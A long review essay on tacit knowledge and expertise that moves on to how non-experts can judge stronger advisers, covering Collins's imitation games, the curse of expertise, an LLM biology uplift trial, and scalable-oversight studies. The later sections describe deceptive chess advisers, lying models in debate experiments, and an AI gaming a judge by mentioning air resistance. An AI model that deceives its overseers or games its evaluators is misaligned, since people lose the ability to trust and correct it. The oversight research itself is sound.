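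A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so the Glasgow physicists had acquired the skill rather than just borrowed it. The three weeks they spent with the Russians may not fully explain their success, though. The crystal they had struggled with after the first visits turned out to be worse than they had been told, and their visitor brought a different one in 1999. An American crystal also gave a high value that summer, so the new crystal probably doesn't explain everything. An Australian group reported repeating the result independently the following month, so here too there was more than one way to succeed.

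### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made tacit knowledge a subject of study in the 1950s and 1960s. He summed up his view by saying that we can know more than we can tell. We recognise a friend's face in a crowd, for example, without being able to say how.

Another of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, along a curve whose radius is roughly v²/(gθ), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of lean. Cyclists do this without knowing the formula, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride.

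Collins later decided that Polanyi had used the term "tacit knowledge" for several different things. Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* lists the three kinds in Collins's 2010 book: relational, somatic and collective. They differ in how much a better explanation could help.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people happen not to have stated, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or don't realise that the listener lacks it. One example is the length of the laser's lead, which can be given in a sentence once someone knows that it matters. Experts often don't know that such a detail matters, and they also omit familiar steps when they tell beginners how to wire a circuit. The blog Commoncog adds that some of this knowledge will probably stay unstated because writing it all down is more trouble than talking.

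Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. A teacher can explain what to practise, but the learner has to do the practising. The limits of human brains and muscles prevent people from balancing a bicycle by following a formula, although a machine that calculates quickly enough can do so. Someone who only has to judge a cyclist may not need this knowledge.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it. Cycling in traffic, for example, requires knowing what local drivers expect, which varies between cities. According to Taber's review of Collins's book, Collins thinks individuals draw on this knowledge like parasites, because it is located in society. An explanation can describe today's customs, but a person has to stay in contact with the community to keep up with changes.

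Scientists use collective knowledge to judge one another. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper that linked bursts of gamma rays to gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that he claimed to have detected years earlier. When Collins asked specialists about the paper for *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he found that he was the only one who had read it. The specialists no longer considered Weber credible. To an outsider, the paper looked as if it might win a Nobel Prize, and nearly 20 years later it still passed a physics archive's automatic screening. A specialist could have told a novice in one sentence to ignore it, but the novice would have needed new advice for the next paper or author.

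### Whether experts follow rules at all

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, thought that explanation has a deeper limit. They described five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice driver follows a rule such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. An expert just changes gear when the situation calls for it. In the Dreyfuses' view, experts normally don't apply rules, even unconsciously. If we ask them for their rules, they go back to the ones they learned as beginners, which don't explain their skill.

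This fits the experience of people who interview experts. But an expert's failure to state a rule is weak evidence that no rule would work, as the chick sexers show. Chess programs that link stored patterns to moves also imitate part of a master's intuition by following explicit rules. The Dreyfuses accepted that experts deliberate when they have time or face something unusual, so the dispute is mainly about what happens when an expert responds immediately.

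The two sides have similar consequences for a novice. Even if a master's intuition consists of 50,000 patterns that someone could write down, nobody could look them up during a game.

Collins objected to a different part of Hubert Dreyfus's philosophy, the argument that computers could not have human-like intelligence without bodies to experience the world with. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, had replied to Dreyfus with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently and knew a great deal about the world, mostly from what people had told her. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger answered that she still had a body with a front and a back. Collins sided with Lenat about language, but he thought computers would fail anyway because they could not become members of a society.

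### Learning to talk like a physicist

This argument led to the idea of interactional expertise, the ability to speak a specialist group's language well enough to understand its work and make sound technical judgments without being able to do that work. Collins and the sociologist Robert Evans contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. In the strongest version of their claim, someone who has only talked with specialists can in principle become indistinguishable from them in any test that uses language alone. They call this a "bold conjecture" that may be wrong (Collins and Evans, 2015, *Expertise Revisited I*).

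They mean something beyond what a person can pick up by reading. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on their earlier book, lists three lower levels. The lowest is "beer-mat knowledge", such as how a bishop moves in chess. Above it are popular understanding and knowledge of the research literature. Someone who has only read the literature may not know what matters to the field, as with Weber's paper.

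An argument Collins had in 2000 shows what he gained by talking. Barry Barish directed LIGO, which was preparing to detect gravitational waves with lasers in 4-kilometre arms. A critic within the project wanted more research on noise first. Barish answered that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise enough, and that arms 100 times as long would provide the remaining sensitivity because a passing wave changes the length of a longer arm by more.

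Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique the full-sized version would need to get more light into the instrument. It had not. Barish agreed that power recycling could add new noise, but he considered this a matter of hard work, not a fundamental obstacle.

A novice can follow Barish's argument once someone explains it, and may then feel convinced, but Collins could see the assumptions behind it. Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation can make readers feel they understand a science when they could not continue the argument themselves. Someone who can raise a good objection may still be wrong. When Collins later tried to work out some principles of data analysis himself, he ended up in another heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

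### Can a judge tell the difference?

Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with an imitation game. A judge questions a real member of a group and someone pretending to be one, then tries to tell from the answers which is which. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reports that judges could not tell people with long experience of a group's language from its members. In the best-known case, they could not distinguish colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision. The researchers explain, in a passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), that colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives.

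Collins also took the test. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered seven technical questions, and nine other physicists read the answers. Seven of them could not decide which one was the physicist, and two chose Collins. The questions involved no mathematics, and the researchers had edited the answers to hide differences in style, so the test covered only part of what a physicist can express.

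In 2015 he tried again with eight new questions, and this time several groups answered. Markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points for how well its writer seemed to know the field, so totals could range from 8 to 32, with a midpoint of 20.

| Who answered | Average total from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average total from two social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
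| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three other physicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 |

To the specialists, Collins looked much more like one of them than the other physicists did. The two social scientists in the last column did not know the field and could hardly tell anyone apart. Collins concludes that the public is very easy to fool, but two people are weak evidence for that, and they had no explanations or adviser to help them. Two physicists from unrelated fields also marked the answers, and neither gave Collins a high score, which does suggest that a general scientific education would not have been enough.

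His fluency took nearly a decade of immersion. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with gravitational-wave physicists than with any other group, and travelled to almost every conference they held. His fluency faded when he saw less of them. In the second test he thought the physicists had given a wrong reason for building a detector underground. His answer had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists in the field had since changed their minds.

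Nobody has shown that talk alone is enough, which is what the strong version of the claim says. Someone who passes a test may have picked up some practical experience along the way, and someone who fails may not have had enough conversation. Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people more deeply immersed in practical work understood it better, but Collins replied that they had probably also heard more talk about it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare people who have had the same conversations but differ in practical experience.

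### Novices in a laboratory with language models

A language model is trained on a huge amount of specialist writing but has no hands-on experience, which puts it in a similar position to the go-betweens in the laser study. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models help novices do practical work. Models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, but these tests don't measure what a person can do in a laboratory.

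The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet only. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The participants then worked on five biology tasks, without human guidance, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

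Four people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. The estimated ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with either a large harm or a large benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

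The group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish.

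A lack of tacit knowledge may not fully explain the low completion rates. Participants received goals without instructions, so they also had to find ordinary facts that someone could have written down. The researchers had expected one task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without language models completed it. Tacit knowledge may still have mattered, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what a written answer has to describe.

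Participants had their assigned help throughout, so the trial did not measure what they could do afterwards without it. The models dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as an estimate of what newer models or more skilled users could achieve.

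## Experts telling beginners how to wire a circuit

The physicists who tried to build a laser from a circuit diagram had worked with electronics for years, but they did not know how long to make one of its wires. A complete beginner needs many more such details, and the person who knows the circuit best may not be the right one to supply them.

In the first study in *Bothered by abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001), experts and beginners told novices how to wire an electronic circuit. The experts used more abstract and advanced statements than the beginners did, and fewer concrete ones. In the second study, novices who had a beginner's instructions did the wiring task better and reported fewer problems with the instructions than those who had an expert's. But novices instructed by an expert did better on a different task in the same domain.

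According to the blogger Erich Keil, in *Expertise* (2022), experts and beginners both made instructional videos, and the beginners had only just learned the task. Half of the novices they taught later repeated the original task, and the other half did a variant. Keil says the novices taught by experts improved more than those taught by beginners, even when they repeated the original task. If so, the experts' instructions were a handicap mainly on the first attempt.

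### The same light on a different battery

Concrete instructions can help a novice with one circuit and fail with the next. Suppose a novice wants to light a small red LED from a 5-volt supply. The LED takes up about 2 volts and should carry about 0.02 amperes. A resistor has to take up the other 3 volts, so its resistance should be 3 ÷ 0.02, or 150 ohms.

Someone who has just built this circuit might say, "Use the resistor with brown, green and brown stripes", which is the colour code for 150 ohms. An expert might say, "Put in a resistor to limit the current." A novice can choose the right part from the first instruction but not from the second, which leaves out the resistor's value.

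Suppose the novice swaps the supply for a 9-volt battery. The striped resistor would let through 7 ÷ 150, or about 0.047 amperes. That is more than twice the intended current and could burn out the LED. A novice who knows that the resistor limits the current has some reason to expect trouble. With the general formula, R = (V − 2) ÷ 0.02, they could work out that they need a 350-ohm resistor.

Someone who needs help with a single judgment now is therefore better off with the beginner's instruction, as long as it was meant for their case, but the instruction doesn't help them tell whether it was. The expert's explanation is more useful to someone who will face many different circuits, even if their first attempt goes worse.

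### Abstract or just well organised

Hinds and colleagues think the experts' abstract concepts helped novices with the new task. But experts may also organise an explanation better. Lachner and Nückles (2013), in *Experts’ Explanations Engage Novices in Deep-Processing*, looked at this in medicine. They gave each of 68 medicine or biology students, on average in their first semester, one of four written explanations of endocarditis, a heart infection. Cardiologists with at least 15 years' experience had written two, and fifth-year medical students had written the other two.

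| Average score out of 9 | Read a fifth-year student's explanation | Read a cardiologist's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, before reading | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Facts, after reading | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Applying the explanation to new questions | 3.6 | 5.4 |

People who read a cardiologist's explanation did reliably better only on the new questions, which included whether endocarditis could cause a stroke. The readers also thought aloud as they studied. Those with a cardiologist's explanation spent 20 percent of their comments connecting it to things they already knew, compared with 11 percent for the other readers, and 33 percent just restating it, compared with 51 percent.

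In an earlier study, Lachner and Nückles found that the coherence of experts' explanations accounted for this advantage, and that the amount of detail they left out made no difference. A typical cardiologist linked all 24 of her concepts together, whereas a typical fifth-year student used 52 concepts in eight fragments with no stated connection between them.

However, Lachner and Nückles chose the two most coherent explanations by experts and the two least coherent by students, so their experiment probably exaggerates the usual difference. It still suggests that an expert could mention the colour of the resistor's stripes without making the explanation less useful later, provided the expert also gives the reason for choosing that resistor.

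### Why experts leave things out

An LED lights only if it is the right way round, usually with its longer leg towards the positive side of the supply. Someone who has wired hundreds of LEDs places them correctly without thinking, so they may not tell a beginner which way round an LED goes. With practice, people stop noticing the separate steps of a task, so they have fewer in mind to report.

Experts may also remember a step but assume that a beginner doesn't need to hear it. In experiments published in 1999, Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long novices would take on tasks. One task, according to OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, was saving and erasing voicemail messages on a mobile phone. The more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time, which Hinds called the curse of expertise. People with intermediate skill predicted more accurately, and Hinds's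 attempts to correct the experts' predictions had little effect.

The same thing happens with facts. Tullis and Feder (2023), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, cite studies in which teachers of many subjects and age groups overestimated what their students knew. In their own experiments, people studied trivia questions and estimated how many novices would know the answers. Tullis and Feder conclude that people's own knowledge consistently biases such estimates.

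Economists have modelled an expert's estimate of how many novices know something as a weighted average of the true figure and the figure he would guess from his own knowledge alone. Suppose that 30 percent of novices know which leg of an LED is positive, but the fact is so familiar to the expert that his own knowledge suggests 90 percent. If he gives that guess a weight of w, his estimate is 90w + 30(1 − w). With w at one half, he estimates 60 percent, twice the true figure. Warning him may not help, since the psychologists Rüdiger Pohl and Wolfgang Hell found that explicit warnings did not reduce this kind of bias.

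Experts can also be wrong about which parts of a subject are hard. Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino found that, among people training to be teachers, those who had studied more advanced mathematics were more likely to believe that students must master equations before they can solve word problems. But students new to algebra often find simple word problems easier. For example, if a waiter earns $80 in a six-hour shift, including $20 in tips, a student can find the waiter's hourly wage by subtracting 20 and dividing by 6. The same student may have no idea how to solve 6x + 20 = 80, so a teacher who starts with the equation to make things simpler is starting with the harder version.

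### Interviewing experts for the missing steps

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interviewing methods for recovering what experts leave out. In a common version, the interviewer asks an expert to list the main stages of a task, then goes back through each stage and asks what the expert does, what prompts them to do it, what else they might have done, and what a beginner would get wrong. The interviewer repeats this with other experts, combines their answers, and asks an expert to check the result. Another version starts from real incidents. For example, researchers asked neonatal nurses about particular babies. Asking an expert "What would you check if the LED didn't light?" would probably get them to mention the longer leg.

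Advocates of these methods often say that experts omit about 70 percent of what a learner needs. Richard Clark, an educational psychologist, and colleagues reported a similar figure for surgeons describing how to place a temporary tube in a damaged leg artery. The researchers compared the surgeons' unaided descriptions with a fuller list compiled through cognitive task analysis. The study is good evidence that surgeons can leave out a great deal, but it covered only a few surgeons and one operation.

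The percentage also depends on how long the fuller list is. Suppose interviews with three experts produce a list of 20 steps, and each expert had mentioned six of them unprompted, omitting 70 percent. If no two of them mentioned the same step, the three together had already named 18 of the 20. Some steps may be alternatives that only one expert uses, and others may be things the learner already knows. Omitting one of these counts the same as omitting a step that the operation fails without.

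There is better evidence on whether the recovered steps help learners. Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon combined studies of training based on cognitive task analysis and found that people who received it scored, on average, about 0.87 standard deviations higher than people who had other training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner with this training did better than about 80 percent of the comparison group. Some of the gain may have come from more careful course design, since instructors who analyse a task this thoroughly usually change how they teach it too.

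### Feeling that one understands

A listener could make up for a poor explanation by noticing what is missing and asking about it. But Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people are bad at noticing gaps even in their own knowledge. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write down step by step how each one works. People lowered their ratings after trying to write the explanations.

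Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker when people rated their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as following a recipe. People can check whether they know a procedure by running through the steps and noticing any gaps, but someone who has used a zip many times may mistake seeing it work for knowing how it works. Concrete steps therefore also help novices because they can more easily tell whether any are missing.

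Technical words can produce a similar feeling about someone else's explanation. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo compared plain and technical versions of the same explanations in nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some explanations were circular, only restating what they were supposed to explain. One was that food waste in landfills increases greenhouse gas emissions because it undergoes chemical transformations that produce greenhouse gases. The technical version named the transformations, hydrolysis and acidogenesis, but didn't explain how they produce the gas. A complete explanation was that the waste breaks down into simpler molecules, microorganisms turn these into acids, and bacteria living without oxygen turn the acids into methane.

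In the first three experiments, which used other topics, people rated explanations from 1 to 7. The table shows how much the technical versions changed the ratings compared with the plain ones. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Type of explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
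|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
| Partial | −0.02* | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08* | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and even with jargon, laypeople rated them well below complete explanations in plain language. Jargon made the better explanations harder to understand, and less satisfying when it replaced plain words.

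Cruz and Lombrozo think people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar words fill it. In line with this, people said that circular explanations had fewer gaps when they contained jargon. Invented words, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", had the same effect, so people could not have been drawn to those explanations by anything they knew about the terms.

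People may have reasonably assumed that an expert could fill in what an explanation left out. In some of the experiments, jargon also made them more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. That is sensible if they can consult one, but a novice who has to decide now may take feeling satisfied with an explanation as a sign that it is good.

### Testing an explanation by using it

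Cruz and Lombrozo tried two ways of correcting the ratings. In one experiment, people had to respond to a follow-up question that only the complete explanation could help them answer. In another, they had to explain the phenomenon themselves. Before explaining it, they rated circular explanations with jargon about 1.1 points more satisfying than circular ones without it. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.5 points. The follow-up question also reduced the difference, but by less.

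Explaining something also slightly improved people's judgment of their own explanations. Of the explanations good enough to analyse, fewer than a quarter of those written after reading jargon contained any. When people left the jargon out, their predictions of how others would rate their explanation barely correlated with the ratings it later received (0.06). After they had written the explanation, the correlation rose to 0.16, which is still very weak. A novice who has tried to explain something is therefore a poor judge of how well they did.

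These experiments measured how people rated explanations, but not what they could do with them. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) distinguishes comprehension from "enabledness", which means knowing how to do or decide something. A novice with one circuit to wire needs enabledness more than comprehension. For the LED, a usable explanation would identify the resistor by its stripes and state that the LED's longer leg goes to the positive side. It would also instruct the novice to check the voltage printed on the supply and use this resistor only if it is 5 volts. A novice can use that cue without understanding Ohm's law, and it guards against the mistake that the beginner's instruction allowed.

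The novice also needs a way to check the result. If the LED stays dark, they can turn it round. But a lit LED does not prove that the circuit is safe, because it would also light, at least for a while, with the wrong resistor on a 9-volt battery. To catch that mistake, they would have to measure the current and know that it should be about 0.02 amperes. An expert who supplies a check therefore has to say which mistakes it would miss, which is easy to leave out for the same reasons as any other step.

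## Lay judges and weaker players advised by a stronger mind

Someone who has wired an LED can see whether it lights, but a weaker chess player may not find out that a move was bad until many moves later. This delay helps an adviser who wants the player to lose. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed studying dishonest advice in this setting. They suggested training some chess programs to help a player win and others to make the player lose, then giving the player one without revealing which kind it was.

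A hostile adviser has to recommend moves that look sound but turn out badly later, because the player would stop listening if it recommended obvious blunders. A friendly adviser can have trouble convincing the player, because the best move sometimes looks strange to a person and a hostile adviser can offer exactly the same reassurances.

Miller and colleagues point out that a player can win more often by following an adviser, even if the player can't judge the advice at all. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and the adviser knows which. Guessing wins 10 percent of the time. If there is a 30 percent chance that the adviser is honest, following the advice wins 30 percent of the time, even though the adviser is probably lying.

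### Two games with lying advisers

In 2023 a group of amateurs tried something similar with human advisers. In the first game, described in *Deception Chess*, a player called Alex had one honest adviser and two who wanted him to lose. He knew he was being lied to, but not by whom. The organiser put Alex's rating at very roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers' at 1500 to 1600. Alex played against the chess program Komodo 12, which the organiser estimated at about 1200 to 1300. He and his advisers discussed the moves online for about two and a half hours.

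Alex won, but he gave one of the liars a 70 percent chance of being the honest adviser. This liar had recommended mostly good moves to gain his trust and planned to betray him later, but the program then played so badly that the liar never had an opportunity.

On move 21, Alex had to choose between two squares for his queen. The honest adviser preferred the more active square. The trusted liar privately agreed that it was better, and so made up a worry that Black might trap the queen there. Alex believed the liar and chose the other square. When the players checked the game with a chess engine, they found that Black really could have trapped the queen, so Alex had made the right move.

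Later the honest adviser recommended a sacrifice that would have led to a simple win, but it looked too suspicious for Alex to follow. Miller and colleagues expected friendly advisers to have this difficulty.

Alex said his advisers suggested many moves that he recognised as good but would not have considered himself. He borrowed the moves without having the stored patterns that bring them to a stronger player's mind, and relied on his own judgment to compare them.

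In a second game, the player, Max, was new to chess and his three advisers were rated around 1900. Again two of them were lying, and this time he lost. At the decisive moment, one liar urged him to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but Max was running out of time. He took the rook and lost his queen. Afterwards he said he was sure that the adviser who urged the capture had been lying, though he may have realised it too late. Max also had trouble with chess notation, and his advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with him, so they argued from general strategic ideas. This made it harder for the honest adviser to show why a particular move was better.

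The organiser never held a third game. One win and one loss are too few to estimate how often a player would detect dishonest advice, especially as the games differed in the player's skill, the advisers' skill and the opponent. But they do show that choosing good moves is different from identifying the honest adviser. Alex won despite misjudging who was honest, while Max lost even though he correctly named a liar.

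### World champions learning from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people some of the program's chess concepts. They searched its internal activity for patterns that might represent concepts, and kept a concept only if another AI program could learn it and if it contained something absent from human games. They then picked positions that illustrated each remaining concept, along with AlphaZero's solutions.

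Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve such positions before and after studying examples with AlphaZero's solutions, and all four improved. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse by chance, all four would improve one time in 16. The study had no comparison group that practised without the solutions, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the task. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary.

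The champions seem to have acquired something, whereas Alex needed fresh advice on every move. But the champions already knew a great deal. A champion who sees an unexpected move can compare it with the move he would have played, work out what each leads to, and see what plan the new move serves. A beginner who saw the same solution would have little more than a list of moves. No beginners took the test, so we can't say how much less they would have learned. The result is much better evidence that an expert can learn a new idea quickly than that a novice can.

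### Non-experts questioning a language model

In the first sandwiching test, Bowman and colleagues asked people multiple-choice questions with four possible answers each. Some came from school, university and professional exams. The others were about a story of about 5,000 words, which people had only five minutes to consult. People could question a language model as much as they liked.

| Percent correct | Exam questions | Story questions |
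|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model, asked directly | 57 | 59 |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 66 | 67 |
| People with the model | 75 | 77 |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90 | 94 |

People working with the model did clearly better than people alone or the model alone. They reported that it helped to ask for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, and to present each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time to see whether the model was consistent. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

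But people could have earned the same score on the exam questions without any of these tactics. On their own, they got 57 percent right, which is what we would expect if they knew 43 percent of the answers and guessed the rest. Suppose they had answered the questions they knew and copied the model's direct answer to the others. If the model was right on 57 percent of those, they would have scored about 76 percent, almost exactly what they did score. This estimate is too high if the model tends to fail on the same questions as people.

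Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found some support for this explanation. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. However, people may talk longer about harder questions, so the long conversations may not have caused the errors.

The same calculation for the story questions gives only 72 percent, 5 points less than people scored. On those questions, people could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story. The model showed them where to look, and they could judge what they found because they read the story as well as anyone. On the specialised exam questions, they often had nothing comparable to check.

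The trial was also easier than real oversight in some ways. Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after each question, so people could learn which tactics worked. They also excluded the strongest person from each of the two groups of five, because both people had outscored the model without help. Access to the model raised people's average confidence on exam questions from 54 to 80 percent. When the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was correct only 81 percent of the time.

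### When people know the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran their own experiments with questions people knew little about, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. They knew that the language model was right most of the time, and the researchers taught them the tactics that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants.

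People improved from about 55 percent to 71 percent after questioning the model, but the model's own answers, collected beforehand, were right 75 percent of the time. Of the 768 questions that people answered in total, the model had been wrong on 192, and people got 72 of these right. Judging by their overall score, they also missed about 100 questions that the model had answered correctly, so their attempts to correct it lost more right answers than they gained.

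The 72 successes overstate how well people detected the model's errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. Four people seem to have chosen the opposite of the answer they meant to give, and six had learned nothing useful from the model. In 40 cases, people either got the model to contradict itself or combined what it told them to work out the answer. So people found a useful reason to doubt the model in only about a fifth of the cases where it had been wrong.

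Contradictions are a cue that a layperson can notice without knowing any law or medicine. They will not help against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently, as Recchia and colleagues point out.

Half of the people also read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. Their overall accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Seeing a case for each side may have made people less inclined to accept whatever the model preferred.

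The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For every question, they read an answer from GPT-4, again right 75 percent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up. For a question about whether a Lojban sentence meant that someone could only cry or only scream, the list began with the two verbs. Anyone who found them in a dictionary could answer the question.

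For questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought at least one item on each list would probably help a non-expert find the right answer. Yet people with the lists got 73 percent right and people without them 74 percent. Doing research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. A list of where to look evidently isn't enough if people can't tell which item matters or how to interpret what they find.

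These results are not unusual. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

### Rejecting a solution and finding its flaw

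Most of these experiments record only whether a judge reached the right verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should also check whether a judge who rejects a bad solution has found its flaw. Its dataset contains long solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or identified its errors, so researchers can compare a judge's objection with the real flaw.

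The falling block from the physics studies shows why this matters. A 2-kilogram block falls 2 metres onto a spring with a stiffness of 400 newtons per metre. A proposed solution makes the same mistake as Chi and colleagues' student by setting the block's weight equal to the spring's force, 20 = 400x, and concludes that the spring compresses by 5 centimetres. Conservation of energy gives 20(2 + x) = ½ × 400x², so the true compression is 50 centimetres, ten times as much.

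Suppose one judge rejects the solution because it doesn't mention air resistance. Another rejects it because the block is still moving when the forces balance. Both verdicts are correct, but only the second judge has found the flaw. Here is how the same two judges would treat four solutions:

| Proposed solution | Correct verdict | Judge who looks for air resistance | Judge who knows the block is still moving |
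|---|---|---|---|
| Balances the forces, doesn't mention air | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Uses energy, says air resistance is negligible | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Balances the forces, says air resistance is negligible | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Uses energy, doesn't mention air | Accept | Reject | Accept |

If a test contains only the first two solutions, both judges score 100 percent. If it contains all four, the first judge scores 50 percent, the same as guessing. Chi and colleagues addressed a similar problem by making the same objects appear with different laws. In ordinary test material, good solutions may also mention their assumptions more often, so a judge could do well for some time by checking only whether assumptions are mentioned.

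An AI system that learns from the first judge's verdicts would learn to mention air resistance, which could win approval for its solutions without making them more accurate. If it learned from the second judge's verdicts instead, it would learn to use energy in its solutions.

Asking judges to mark the faulty line would expose the difference immediately. It also makes a lucky guess less likely, since someone who guesses has a one-in-two chance of reaching the right verdict but only a one-in-eight chance of picking the faulty line in an eight-line solution. However, an expert must locate the flaw first, which is expensive and may be impossible for work that no expert can check.

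### Two advisers who disagree

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. The judge may not be able to find a flaw, but the opposing system can point it out. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so the honest side would usually win.

Early tests gave mixed results. Short debates about a story didn't help human judges choose the right answer. Later experiments were more encouraging when the debaters could quote from a story that the judge could not see. These judges had the expertise to understand the story but lacked access to it, so a quotation could supply what was missing.

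Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. People judged a claim, questioned either two debaters or a single adviser, and judged it again. All the advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to scientific references. The single adviser argued for a side assigned at random, so about half the time it defended a falsehood. The results below combine the paper's figures for judges who at first agreed or disagreed with the adviser:

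| | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser arguing for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser arguing for a falsehood | 61% | 37% |
| Two advisers debating | 63% | 70% |

A single adviser persuaded judges even when it was wrong, though somewhat less often than when it was right. When it contradicted judges, it changed the minds of 75 percent of those who had been wrong and 51 percent of those who had been right. Debate mainly helped judges keep correct answers. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 9 percent of debates, compared with 23 percent of sessions with one adviser.

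This comparison favours debate, because few people would consult an adviser that is wrong half the time. Based on the table, judges with a single adviser who told the truth 70 percent of the time would have done about as well as judges of a debate. The case for debate is stronger if the judge doesn't know how often the adviser lies, or if the adviser might lie about exactly the questions that matter.

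*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). The debaters were copies of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5. After reading a debate, people improved from 41 to 58 percent correct. People who questioned a single adviser, again assigned a side at random, went from 51 to 49 percent.

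The gain of 16 points probably overstates the benefit. The debate group happened to start 10 points lower, so part of its gain may be regression to the mean. The final scores differ by only 9 points. Judging by the reported percentages, the groups had 92 and 80 people, so chance could produce a difference of that size. A score of 58 percent on questions with two options is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

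Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a related question. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed might read a debate about US policy towards them in the 1970s, then answer whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. People got 58 percent of these questions right, compared with 51 percent before a debate, a difference that could again be due to chance. This study comes closest to testing whether debate judges learn anything, but its result is inconclusive.

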